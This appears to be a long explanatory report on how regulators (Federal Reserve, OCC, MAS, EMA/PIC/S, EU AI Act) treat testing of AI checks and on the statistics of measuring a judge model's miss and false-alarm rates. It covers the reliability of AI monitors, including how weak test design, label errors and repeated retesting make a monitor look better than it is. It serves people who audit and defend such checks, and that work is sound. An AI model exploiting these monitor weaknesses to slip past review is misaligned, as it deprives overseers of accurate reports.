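The second reading fits the footnote better, because the agencies add there that a bank's own risk management and governance should determine the controls for any tool the guidance does not cover. Sullivan & Cromwell also conclude that generative AI is not exempt from general expectations. But supporters of the first reading are right that the agencies have not described what adequate control of a judge model would look like. Another opinion piece, American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*,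 complains that bankers must sort out many of their concerns about AI themselves. The dispute probably matters less than the attention it gets would suggest, because even models covered by SR 26-2 face no enforceable requirements under it. But a bank whose tool is not covered lacks an agreed description of good practice to show an examiner.

The June piece also claims that validation before deployment is "nearly impossible" for tools that keep changing. That seems too strong, because a bank can test the version it is about to use and test again when it learns that the vendor has replaced that version.

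In April, OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the agencies planned to issue a request for information, a formal call for public comment, "in the near future". The request would cover model risk in general and banks' use of generative and agentic AI in particular. By early December, the agencies did not appear to have issued it.

Tolomia (2026) wrote that the OCC and the Federal Reserve now raise AI in every routine bank examination, mostly to gather facts and without mandating particular practices. Tolomia cited a Reuters report based on three people with knowledge of the matter. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reported in September that the agencies' umbrella group had published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners.

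On 4 November, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework called *Super Intelligence*. The name comes from a recent executive order and replaces "artificial intelligence", so the framework covers ordinary language models. It mainly addresses the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. Examiners are to focus more on the consequences of failure, the authority a bank has given the system and the degree of human oversight than on technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts.

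Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises the framework's sixteen components for banks, and several bear directly on checks. A bank may document what a system is and is not meant to do, before deployment and after a material change. It may adjust how often it tests, and how independent the testing is, for systems whose answers vary or that a vendor updates continuously. Its monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could do material harm. Monitoring rare events would help with the advice check, where breaches are probably rare.

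Nearly every recommendation in the OCC's supervisory framework uses "may" or "could". Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Many banks will surely do so anyway, because they can learn from it what examiners may ask.

In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, proposed guidelines on AI risk management that cover generative AI and AI agents as well as conventional models. Financial institutions would keep an inventory of their AI uses and rate each one by its impact, its complexity and how heavily the institution relies on it. Controls such as testing, human oversight, monitoring and change management would be proportionate to that rating. Replacing a classifier with a judge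 model could raise the check's complexity rating, but the guidelines would still cover it. Like the US agencies, MAS left the choice of error rates to the institution.

### Draft Annex 22 on medicines manufacturing

Medicines regulators have gone into far more detail. In Europe, inspectors check medicine factories against a guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP). *Annex 22* is a six-page draft addition to that guide on artificial intelligence. Inspectors at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) wrote it with PIC/S, an international network of medicines inspectorates, and opened it for consultation in July 2025. It applies to trained models in "critical" uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity.

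A hypothetical factory fills glass vials with an injectable medicine. Human inspectors look for cracks and for particles floating in the liquid, and the company wants to replace the inspectors with a camera and a trained classifier. The classifier checks vials, not another AI system, but almost every clause that applies to it would also suit the bank's advice check.

The company starts by describing the intended use, including all common and rare variations in the images the camera will capture. Where applicable, it divides these images into subgroups, for instance by type and severity of defect, production site or equipment. A process expert, not only a data scientist, is responsible for this description and for the acceptance criteria. The company must document and approve both before acceptance testing begins, a timing requirement that SR 26-2 lacks.

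The draft also sets a minimum for the criteria: they should be at least as high as the performance of the process that the model replaces. The company therefore has to find out how good its human inspectors are, which it may never have measured. Suppose that 90% of defective vials are cracked and 10% contain particles, and that a trial gives these detection rates:

| | Human inspectors | Classifier |
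|---|---|---|
| Cracked vials | 92% | 95% |
| Vials with particles | 70% | 50% |
| All defective vials | 89.8% | 90.5% |

The classifier is slightly better overall but much worse at finding particles. PIC/S allows criteria to differ between subgroups but does not specify whether the minimum applies to each one. The minimum should apply to each subgroup, at least where one defect is more dangerous than another. Otherwise a company could report an improvement when its classifier finds more cracks but misses more particles.

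The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE, 2025) raised another difficulty with this clause in its response to the consultation: introducing AI may change the process so much that a direct comparison becomes impossible. The bank has a similar problem if its assistant is a new service, because there is no earlier process whose miss rate could serve as the minimum. As a decent substitute, the bank could measure how many breaches its compliance officers catch when they read the same conversations.

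PIC/S asks for test data that cover every subgroup and include enough samples from each to calculate the results with "adequate statistical confidence", but it gives no minimum number. Ten vials with particles would be too few by almost any standard, since a classifier that caught all ten might still have a true miss rate of about 30%.

The labels need "a very high degree of correctness". A company might achieve this by having several experts verify them independently, or by using validated equipment or laboratory tests. The bank would find this clause harder to meet than the factory, because a laboratory can settle whether a speck is glass, but two compliance lawyers may never agree on whether a remark about bonds was a recommendation. PIC/S also discourages companies from using generative AI to produce test data or labels, and wants a full justification if they do. The BlackRock team's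 synthetic conversations, which a language model labelled, would need that justification.

### Keeping developers away from the test data

The draft's strictest clauses are those on independence. A company can collect its test data after it has finished developing the model, or set them aside before training starts. If it sets them aside, the developers must never have had access to them. The company keeps the data in a single repository with access controls and an audit trail (a log of who opened or changed what), and there should be no copies elsewhere. It also records which data it used for testing, when, and how many times.

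Counting how often the test vials are used would expose a team that kept adjusting its classifier and retesting it on the same vials, much as the bank's developer did with the 40 conversations. Such retesting spoils a test even if no developer ever sees the vials. Testing on a new photograph of a vial from the training set causes a similar problem, because the classifier has already been trained on that vial. PIC/S rules out reusing physical objects from training in the final test unless the relevant features are independent.

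Small firms may not have enough people to separate testers from developers. They can instead use the "4-eyes principle", under which someone who may have seen the test data works on the model only alongside a colleague who has not. This is realistic but weaker than full separation, because the colleague may not notice when knowledge of the test data influences the work.

Before the test, the company approves a plan with the criteria, the steps and the method of calculation. Afterwards it keeps the documentation, the actual test data and, where relevant, the vials. It must investigate and "fully justify" any departure from the plan, including any decision to omit data. The same wording applies when the model fails to meet the acceptance criteria. This is a little worrying because, read literally, it might let a company explain a failed test when it should fix the model.

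ISPE wanted much of this detail removed. It argued that regulators should state what they want and leave the method to industry, because prescriptive text ages quickly and discourages better techniques. It proposed keeping only the first sentence on independence, which states the principle that nobody may use test data for development. It also suggested deleting the requirement to approve acceptance criteria before testing, although its replacement text would still have a company draw up a full plan beforehand.

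ISPE is right that methods become outdated, but a general principle cannot do the job of access logs. An inspector who arrives a year later can verify that developers stayed away from the test data only if somebody kept a record at the time. ISPE itself seems to have been undecided about this, since another of its comments keeps the access controls, the audit trail and the ban on copies.

### Undecided outcomes and retesting

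PIC/S also expects the company to review the reasons for a model's classifications. Where applicable, the system should record which features of the input mattered, for example with a heat map over the photograph. Suppose all the defective vials in the training photographs were on a scratched tray. The classifier might learn to recognise the tray instead of the defects, and it would still test well if the test vials were on the same trays. A heat map could reveal the mistake before the factory moved to new trays.

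The system should log a confidence score for each verdict where applicable, and the company should consider having it return "undecided" when confidence is very low. Undecided vials would presumably go to a human inspector. PIC/S does not explain how to count them, though this can change the result considerably. Suppose that out of 100 cracked vials, the classifier rejects 88, passes 2 and is undecided about 10. Leaving out the undecided vials gives a miss rate of about 2%. If the inspectors then overlook three of the ten, the factory has missed 5%. The company should report the second figure, because patients receive whatever the whole process lets through. An undecided option also does not help with confident mistakes like those of the BlackRock team's judge model.

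Before the classifier goes live, the company puts the model, the surrounding system and the whole process under change control. It must then evaluate whether each change requires a retest, and fully justify any decision not to retest. This includes changes to the physical objects being inspected, so if a new supplier's glass has a faint green tint, the company must consider a retest even though the software hasn't changed. The company also monitors the classifier's performance, which could drop if a lamp fades, and separately checks whether incoming vials still resemble those it planned for.

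Under the draft, companies may test a model less thoroughly if it only advises a human operator who makes the decision, but they must train the operator, monitor the operator's performance as for any other manual process, and keep records. Depending on how critical the process is, someone may have to review every output. ISPE objected that such a requirement could discourage companies from using machine learning, and preferred automatic alerts that call in an expert when something looks wrong. Relying on alerts would save a great deal of labour, but the alerts would then need testing too. The draft's approach at least doesn't count a human as a safeguard without evidence that the human notices errors.

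### The bar on generative AI

Under the PIC/S draft, a judge model could not do any of this work in a critical process. The draft covers only models that are static, meaning they do not learn during use, and deterministic, meaning identical inputs always produce identical outputs. Models without these properties "should not be used in critical GMP applications", and the drafters conclude that this excludes generative AI and large language models. Companies may use them in non-critical applications if qualified staff are always responsible for making sure the outputs are suitable.

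A rule based on measured variation would fit the concern behind the ban better than barring a whole class of technology, though inspectors would find it harder to apply. The concern is that if the same vial can pass on Monday and fail on Tuesday, a company cannot be sure that a test in January describes the model it is using in June, and an inspector who repeats the test may get a different answer. But some language models are static, such as an open-weight model on the company's own servers, and a company can configure one to vary much less. A deterministic model can also be inaccurate.

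ISPE asked the drafters to allow generative, probabilistic and continuously learning models in critical uses where a company can justify them with rigorous evaluation. Its best argument is that the draft divides uses into critical and non-critical by whether they have a "direct impact" but doesn't define that phrase, while existing international guidance on drug quality already recognises three levels of impact. A judge model that reads a batch record and flags missing signatures for a human reviewer could count as critical or non-critical. Cautious companies would probably treat it as critical and decide not to use it.

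ISPE was less convincing on measurement. It argued that traditional measures such as recall (the share of real defects that a model finds) do not apply to generative outputs. But recall does work for a judge model, because its verdicts are either right or wrong. ISPE suggested alternatives including relevance, coherence and the Brier score. The Brier score is a sensible measure of calibration. It is the average squared gap between a model's stated probability and the outcome, so a verdict given with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Coherence does not show that an answer is correct, since a coherent answer can still approve a contaminated batch.

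GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that the EMA has since been reassessing the bar on generative AI, after respondents to the consultation supported the technology. The agency scheduled a workshop for 30 June and 1 July 2026 to gather expert views on guardrails and other ways to limit the risk. It planned to broadcast the first day, hold the second in private with the drafting group, and issue a report afterwards. According to Scilife, a software vendor that follows the subject, the inspectors aim under their work plan to send a final text to the European Commission in the last quarter of 2026, but no adoption date has been set. Until the text is adopted, the 2011 general annex on computerised systems remains in force, and companies can treat the clauses above as a strong hint of what inspectors want.

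### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies across industries. Its testing duties cover "high-risk" systems, which include systems that score people's creditworthiness, price their life or health insurance, or screen job applicants, as well as AI in certain regulated products such as medical devices. The bank's credit-scoring model is therefore high-risk, but its website assistant probably is not. Most duties fall on the provider, which is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A bank that builds its own credit model is a provider.

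Under Article 9, providers must manage risks throughout the system's life and test the system before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". Acceptance criteria are therefore a legal requirement, and the word "probabilistic" shows that legislators expected systems to be wrong sometimes. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, though the legislators did not define "appropriate". The provider must state the accuracy level and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use. Article 10 requires test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors.

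These duties apply directly to the high-risk system and only indirectly to a check on it. Suppose an employer's recruitment tool writes a summary of each applicant, and a filter blocks summaries that mention health or pregnancy. The filter is one of the provider's risk-reduction measures under Article 9. The provider must show that the remaining risk is acceptable, and it can hardly do so without knowing how often the filter misses such summaries, but no article specifically requires that miss rate.

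Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, so that people can later identify risks and monitor operation. Providers and users must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period, while providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years. An auditor who arrives after nine months might find a full description of the system but no record of what it did. A company that wants its checks to be auditable for a year would need to keep its logs for longer than six months, subject to data protection law.

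Article 17 requires a quality management system with written procedures for testing before, during and after development, and for managing modifications. Banks that comply with EU financial rules on internal governance are treated as meeting most of this article. Article 72 requires providers to follow a documented plan for collecting and analysing data on how the system performs after release.

The EU AI Act is weakest on independence. For most of the high-risk uses it lists, including credit and recruitment, the provider assesses its own compliance without an outside body. New York City's law on hiring tools, by contrast, requires a bias audit by an independent auditor.

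The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, which the Commission proposed in November 2025 to amend the rules, moves these dates to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. A main reason for the delay was the slow progress of harmonised standards, the technical documents that should give words like "appropriate" a testable meaning. Once the Commission has cited such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their original deadlines, and their draft on quality management systems, prEN 18286, reached public consultation only in October 2025. Without a cited standard, a provider has to choose its own thresholds and be ready to defend them.

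| Property | Federal Reserve, SR 26-2 (guidance) | OCC framework (guidance for examiners) | PIC/S, Annex 22 (draft) | EU AI Act (binding, high-risk duties deferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-set thresholds | Assumes the bank has thresholds, with no rule on when to set them | Thresholds may reflect consequences and expected variability | Approved before testing, and no lower than the performance of the replaced process | Defined before testing |
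| Representative data | Critical assessment of data quality and relevance | Data governance may address representativeness | All subgroups, common and rare variations, verified labels | Relevant and sufficiently representative |
| Independence | Enough for validators to stay objective | May vary with the use case | Developers have no access to test data, with a 4-eyes fallback | Mostly self-assessment by the provider |
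| Monitoring | Ongoing, at a frequency that suits the model | May cover averages and rare, harmful events | Regular, for both performance and changes in inputs | Documented plan for the period after release |
| Records | "Adequate" documentation | May document purpose, permitted actions and changes | Test plan, test data, access logs and justification for not retesting | Automatic logs for at least six months, technical documentation for ten years |
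| Generative AI | Excluded | Main subject | Barred from critical uses, under reassessment | Covered if the system is high-risk |

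## How much testing it takes to show that a check is reliable

PIC/S leaves each company to work out how many test samples it needs. The calculation is fairly simple once the company has chosen its limit, but the number is usually larger than people expect, especially when real violations are rare.

### Tests without a single error

If a check gets a share e of items wrong and a tester draws n items at random, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − e)^n. A check that is wrong one time in ten will therefore show no errors in about 7% of 25-item tests.

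Statisticians usually express this as a 95% upper bound, the error rate that would produce a clean test only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − e)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for e gives:

e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is roughly 3/n. After 25 clean items, the true error rate could be as high as 11%. A company that wants to show a rate below 1% needs 299 clean items, and more if it finds an error or two:

| To show an error rate below | Items needed with no errors | With one error | With two errors |
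|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

Only real violations count as items when measuring the miss rate. The hypothetical bank wants the judge model that looks for investment advice to have a miss rate of at most 5%. To show this, the bank needs at least 59 conversations that contain a personal recommendation, and the judge model must catch all of them. Measuring the false alarm rate takes a separate set of 59 acceptable conversations.

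A test with 59 violations is the smallest that can succeed, but it is a poor choice because the bank would reject even a very good judge model almost half the time. A model with a true miss rate of 1% would catch all 59 only 55% of the time. With 181 violations and up to four misses allowed, the same model would pass 96% of the time, while a model with a true miss rate of 5% would still pass less than 5% of the time. *Best Practice* (2026) recommends this kind of calculation, called a power analysis, for choosing the number of test items. The guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU. It mainly concerns tests of what models can do and excludes safeguard testing, but the arithmetic is the same. The bank has to fix the number of allowed misses in advance, as with any acceptance criterion.

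### When one conversation in 200 is a breach

Suppose the bank's website gets busier and now handles 100,000 conversations a month, of which 0.5% contain a personal recommendation. The judge model has a sensitivity of 90% (a miss rate of 10%) and a specificity of 98% (a false alarm rate of 2%). An average month then looks like this:

| | Breach | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 450 | 1,990 | 2,440 |
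| Not flagged | 50 | 97,510 | 97,560 |
| Total | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

Fewer than one in five flagged conversations is a real breach. The judge model flags 90% of breaches and only 2% of acceptable conversations, but acceptable conversations are so much more common that most flags are false. Overall accuracy is useless here because a program that never flagged anything would be right 99.5% of the time, compared with about 98% for the judge model.

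The bank's reviewers read the 2,440 flagged conversations, so they can count the 450 real breaches among them. The 50 breaches the judge model missed are among the other 97,560 conversations. A specialist could look for them by reading 1,000 unflagged conversations chosen at random, but that sample will contain no breaches about 60% of the time. If it contains none, the upper bound on the share of breaches among unflagged conversations is 0.3%, or about 290 conversations. The judge model might then have caught only 450 of 740 breaches, a sensitivity of 61%.

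Lawyers have argued about this problem for years, because parties to a lawsuit often use software to find the relevant documents among millions. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021) define two easily confused measures in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*. Recall is the same as sensitivity, while elusion is the share of unreviewed documents that are relevant. The bank could truthfully report that elusion is at most 0.3%, and a risk committee might not realise that the same sample is consistent with a miss rate of 39%. Webber (2012) notes in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* that errors in such estimates are most serious where a segment is large and relevant items are scarce, as in the bank's unflagged pile.

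A larger sample raises the sensitivity the bank can show, but slowly. To show a sensitivity of at least 80%, the bank would need to review about 2,600 unflagged conversations and find no misses. If there are 50 misses among all the unflagged conversations, a sample of that size has only about a one-in-four chance of containing none.

Reports often describe a sample by its margin of error, such as "±5% at 95% confidence". *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021), a critique of sales claims about document review, points out that this is just another way of saying "a random sample of size 385". The margin applies to a share of all items, not to the miss rate, which depends only on the violations in the sample. In 385 random conversations, the bank would find about two breaches on average, and none about 15% of the time.

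The bank would have to label about 36,000 randomly chosen conversations to find 181 breaches. Adding breaches on purpose takes much less work, but the miss rate then applies only to the added breaches, and real ones on the live site may be harder to catch.

### Correcting the flag rate

Managers may also want to know how often the assistant gives advice, whether or not the judge model catches it. The judge model flags 2.44% of conversations, nearly five times the true rate of 0.5%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends correcting the flagged rate with a method that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests.

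The derivation takes two lines. Let π be the true share of breaches, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. Flags come either from breaches that the judge model catches or from acceptable conversations that it wrongly flags:

flag rate = Se × π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π)

Solving for π gives:

π = (flag rate + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

For the bank, this is (0.0244 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1), or 0.0044 / 0.88, which is 0.5%. The correction recovers the right answer because the example uses the true error rates. In practice the bank has to estimate them from labelled conversations, and small mistakes matter a great deal:

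| What the bank believes | Corrected breach rate |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity 90%, specificity 98% (the truth) | 0.50% |
| Sensitivity 80%, specificity 98% | 0.56% |
| Sensitivity 90%, specificity 98.5% | 1.06% |
| Sensitivity 90%, specificity 97.5% | −0.07% |

A half-point error in specificity either doubles the result or makes it negative, which is impossible, while a ten-point error in sensitivity hardly changes it. Half-point errors are common because an estimate of specificity from 1,000 acceptable conversations has a standard error (its typical distance from the truth) of 0.44 points. Lee and colleagues give a variance formula that includes this uncertainty. If the bank has labelled 1,000 acceptable conversations and 200 breaches, the formula gives a 95% interval from zero to about 1.5%.

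Pinterest has the same problem when it measures how often users view content that violates its policies. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) calculate that if 0.1% of views go to violating content and the labelling model has a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the measured rate is almost double the true one. Pinterest therefore tunes its prompts to reduce false alarms first, provided recall stays high enough. As a rule of thumb, it applies the Rogan–Gladen correction once the false alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. At the bank, false alarms make up more than four fifths of the measured rate.

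Uncertainty about the judge model's error rates can also decide whether a system passes a test. Suppose the bank must show that fewer than 1% of conversations contain advice. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts such a limit into a limit on the flag rate, then lowers it to allow for chance. If the bank knew the error rates exactly, the flag rate would have to be below 2.79%, and the assistant would pass with its actual rate of 2.44%. With error rates estimated from the same 1,200 labelled conversations, the flag rate would have to be below 2.15%, so the assistant would fail even though its true breach rate is half the limit. Feng and colleagues call the loss from having to estimate the error rates the "Oracle Gap". For the assistant to pass, the bank would need nearly three times as many labelled acceptable conversations.

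### Prediction-powered inference and stratified sampling

Prediction-powered inference instead uses human labels to correct the judge model's flag rate. The bank has specialists label a random sample of conversations, then subtracts the average difference between the flags and the labels in that sample from the flag rate for all its traffic. If the judge model flags 24 of 1,000 sampled conversations and the specialists find five breaches, the flag rate in the sample is 1.9 percentage points too high. Subtracting that from the 2.44% flag rate for all traffic gives an estimated breach rate of 0.54%.

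A refinement called PPI++ weights the flags to make the estimate as precise as possible. For the bank, the best weight is about 0.18, because fewer than one in five flags is a real breach. If the flags are worthless, the weight falls to zero and the estimate is just the specialists' count.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, provide variance formulas for these methods. The table applies them to the bank's figures, with 1,000 human labels in each case, and adds two simpler designs for comparison:

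| How the bank uses 1,000 labels | Standard error, in percentage points (true rate 0.5%) |
|---|---|
| Random sample, Rogan–Gladen correction | 0.51 |
| Random sample, basic prediction-powered inference | 0.45 |
| Random sample, judge model ignored | 0.22 |
| Random sample, PPI++ | 0.20 |
| 300 flagged and 700 unflagged conversations, weighted by the size of each pile | 0.10 |

Rogan–Gladen and basic prediction-powered inference do worse than using human labels alone, because breaches are rare and random false alarms add more noise than the flags add information. Lee and colleagues derive a general condition under which a corrected judge model beats human labels alone. The condition is easiest to meet when the true rate is near one half. None of the seven judge models they assessed on Chatbot Arena, a benchmark of human preferences, met the condition, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier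 benchmark. A bank should check this condition before buying a correction tool to save on labelling.

Stratified sampling, which divides the traffic into groups and samples each one separately, gives the best result in the table. Flagged conversations are only 2.4% of the traffic, so a random sample of 1,000 contains about 24 of them. The bank learns more by reading 300 flagged conversations. It must then weight each group's results by its share of the traffic, or it would greatly overestimate the breach rate.

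Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, compared these approaches on three sets of human preferences and on 19 systems that answer questions with citations. They sorted items into ten bins by the judge model's score, sampled each bin in proportion to its size, and averaged the human labels. Adding the best fixed correction reduced the mean squared error by only another 1.00% to 5.27% in their main tests. The methods overlap in the bank's figures too, where sampling the two piles in proportion to their size gives a standard error of 0.20 points, the same as PPI++. The improvement to 0.10 comes entirely from reading extra flagged conversations.

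Liu and colleagues also found that uneven sampling can backfire when the judge model is confident but human labels vary. Suppose 7,560 of the bank's unflagged conversations have middling scores and contain 40 of the 50 misses, while the other 90,000 contain ten. A plain random sample of 1,000 estimates the number of misses with a standard error of about 70. Taking 370 of the 1,000 from the middling group reduces the standard error to 47. Taking 800 from that group raises it back to 70, because the remaining 200 are too few to cover the other 90,000 conversations well. The bank does not know in advance where its misses are, and a small pilot may mislead it. When Liu and colleagues used pilot labels to guide the sampling on the citation systems, their ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

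Corrections can still be worth adding within groups. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) reports considerably tighter intervals than the unstratified method when the judge model, or the system under test, performs differently across subject areas. But proportional sampling by score, with a plain weighted average, is a sensible default because it needs no pilot and an auditor can repeat the calculation in a spreadsheet.

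Pinterest runs a more aggressive version daily and has used the system for over a year. It samples content with a probability that rises with the number of views and with a risk score from its existing safety models, and it gives even low-risk content some chance of selection. It then divides each sampled item's contribution to the estimate by that item's probability of selection, so a poor risk score makes the estimate less precise without biasing it. A language model labels the sample, and the company checks those labels against human ones. Dobi and colleagues say that using the model reduced costs more than tenfold compared with human review.

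All of these methods estimate the breach rate, but sensitivity remains harder to estimate. Even in the best design in the table, the 700 unflagged conversations contain no missed breaches about 70% of the time. With so few missed breaches, the usual interval of roughly two standard errors either side of the estimate is unreliable, so the bank should use the exact bound from the clean-test formula for the unflagged conversations.

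### Three hundred cases from thirty templates

The formulas so far require independent items. Test items often aren't independent because people generate many of them from a few patterns. A developer might write 30 templates, such as "I am [age] and want to retire at [age], should I buy [product]?", and fill in each one ten ways. If the judge model misses one version, it will probably miss others from the same template.

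Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, which is 1 + (m − 1) × ρ. Here m is the number of cases per template and ρ is the correlation between results within a template. With ten cases per template and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5. The 300 cases are worth 300 / 5.5, or about 55 independent ones. If all 300 come out clean, the upper bound on the error rate is about 5.3%, when the simple formula would give 1%. (The adjustment is approximate, because the design effect describes the variance of an average.)

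More versions of the same templates barely help:

| Test set, with a correlation of 0.5 | Total cases | Worth about |
|---|---|---|
| 30 templates, 10 cases each | 300 | 55 |
| 30 templates, 20 cases each | 600 | 57 |
| 60 templates, 5 cases each | 300 | 100 |
| 300 templates, 1 case each | 300 | 300 |

The correlation is hard to estimate when the judge model makes few mistakes, and impossible to estimate from a test with no mistakes. A cautious tester could count each template as one independent case and claim only 30 cases, which puts the upper bound at 9.5%.

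Real conversations also cluster. If the bank advertises a new bond fund, hundreds of customers may ask nearly the same question in the same week, and the assistant may give them all the same bad answer. A sample from that week contains fewer independent conversations than its size suggests. A sample spread over the quarter would be better.

Running the same cases again does not solve the problem either. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft on automated testing, AI 800-2, which NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes as a set of preliminary, voluntary practices. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft distinguishes the variation that arises because a model may answer the same item differently each time from the variation that comes from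 using a different set of items. If the bank runs its 300 cases five times each, it learns a lot about the variation between runs but almost nothing about conversations unlike those in the 30 templates.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published in February as AI 800-3, formalises this distinction. It separates "benchmark accuracy", performance on a fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", performance on all the similar questions that someone might have asked. An organisation that relies on a check needs the second figure, which has a wider interval, because customers will not repeat the test questions. In tests of 22 language models, according to NIST's *New Report*, some pairs of models could differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

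Keller and colleagues recommend generalized linear mixed models, a form of regression in which each question has its own difficulty. This method separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. AI models averaged about 83% on each of two sets of reasoning tasks. On word problems about small tables, they were fairly consistent on each question, and their scores varied more between questions. On logic problems, they were less consistent on each question. The bank could add the template to the regression as another level of grouping. The method usually gives narrower intervals than simple averages, but it requires more assumptions, and a tester with 59 breaches and no misses has too little data to check them.

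### Wrong reference labels

When breaches are rare, a few wrong reference labels can also ruin an estimate of sensitivity. Suppose the bank's specialists label the whole month and find all 500 breaches, but also wrongly label 0.5% of the acceptable conversations as breaches. That adds about 500 false breaches to the 500 real ones. The judge model correctly passes nearly all of the false ones, but each pass counts as a miss, so its sensitivity appears to be 46% when it is really 90%.

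Wrong labels can also make a check look better than it is. If the specialists overlook 40 of the 50 breaches that the judge model misses, the model will appear to catch 450 out of 460, a sensitivity of 98%. This could easily happen if the specialists see the judge model's verdict before they decide, or if a language model with similar blind spots sets the labels. The bank should hide the verdicts from its labellers.

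The Princeton researchers found label errors in a widely used customer-service benchmark. When the answer key was wrong, the benchmark marked a model that confidently solved the task as overconfident. On a subset of tasks without the known errors, nearly all the AI agents scored better at predicting their own failures. The researchers warn that such errors can distort measures of reliability more than they distort accuracy.

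A bank can limit the damage by having a second specialist recheck every conversation where the judge model and the label disagree. It should also have a random sample of the agreements rechecked. Otherwise, corrections to the labels can only favour the judge model, and cases where both are wrong stay hidden.

### Testing until something passes

A 95% bound allows a bad check to pass 5% of the time, so a developer who tests many bad checks is likely to see at least one pass. Suppose a developer writes 20 prompts, each with a true miss rate of 5%, and accepts any that catches all 59 breaches in a test. If the results were independent, at least one prompt would pass about 63% of the time. The figure is somewhat lower when the prompts share a test set, because similar prompts tend to miss the same cases.

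If the developer writes all 20 prompts before seeing any results, they can divide the 5% by 20 and hold each prompt to that stricter standard. Each prompt must then catch 117 breaches without a miss, instead of 59. This correction does not work if the developer reads the failures and rewrites the prompt to fix them. The rewritten prompt must then be tested on unseen cases.

The International Network suggests splitting test items into a handful for exploration, 70% to 80% for tuning, and 20% to 30%, unseen during tuning, for the final evaluation. It says failing to separate the data is one of the most common and consequential mistakes developers make when adjusting prompts and settings. The percentages are a rule of thumb. If the bank has 200 labelled breaches, the final test would get 40 to 60 of them, which is barely enough to support a 5% limit even if the judge model catches every one.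 The bank should work out the size of the final test first and tune on whatever remains.

Stopping a test early can cause a similar bias. Lewis and colleagues describe reviewers who check their progress against a sample of relevant documents and stop as soon as they have found half of that sample. With ten documents in the sample, they have found about 45% of all the relevant documents on average. With 100, the shortfall is half a percentage point, so this bias matters mostly in small tests.

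### When live traffic changes

A test result applies to traffic that resembles the sample. Customers, products and the assistant change, and the methods above handle these changes differently.

Prediction-powered inference requires the labelled conversations to be a random subset of the traffic, so the bank cannot use it with a test set to which it has deliberately added breaches. Rogan–Gladen works with such a set, and Lee and colleagues show that it stays unbiased when the share of breaches changes, as long as the judge model's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. This is a small advantage for the bank, although they present it as an important one. The correction is very imprecise when breaches are rare, and the judge's error rates may well change too.

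In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared two language models on biology questions, using a judge model to grade the answers. One model was 4.8 points more accurate, but when Fiedler applied the same sensitivity and specificity to both, the Rogan–Gladen correction put it 33 points behind (95% interval: 19 to 49). The judge was much worse at grading the more accurate model's answers, and it was too weak in general for the correction to work well. The correction's denominator, Se + Sp − 1, was only 0.09 for one model and 0.38 for the other, and a smaller denominator magnifies any error in the numerator. PPI++, with separate labels for each model, correctly put the more accurate model ahead but overstated the gap at about 15 points.

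The bank's judge model is far better, with a denominator of 0.88, but the bank would make a similar mistake if it replaced its assistant and kept using the old error rates. Suppose the new assistant gives advice just as often but spreads it across several turns, so that the judge model's sensitivity falls from 90% to 50%. The flag rate drops from 2.44% to 2.24%. Correcting this with the old error rates gives a breach rate of 0.27%, down from 0.50%, so the bank would think that the new assistant had nearly halved the breach rate.

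False alarms can cause the opposite mistake, where the breach rate appears to rise although the assistant behaves no worse. If a new product line raises the false alarm rate from 2% to 2.5%, the corrected breach rate more than doubles, to 1.07%. For this reason, Pinterest labels the same sample again and sends the most influential items to policy specialists before it accepts that a sudden rise is real.

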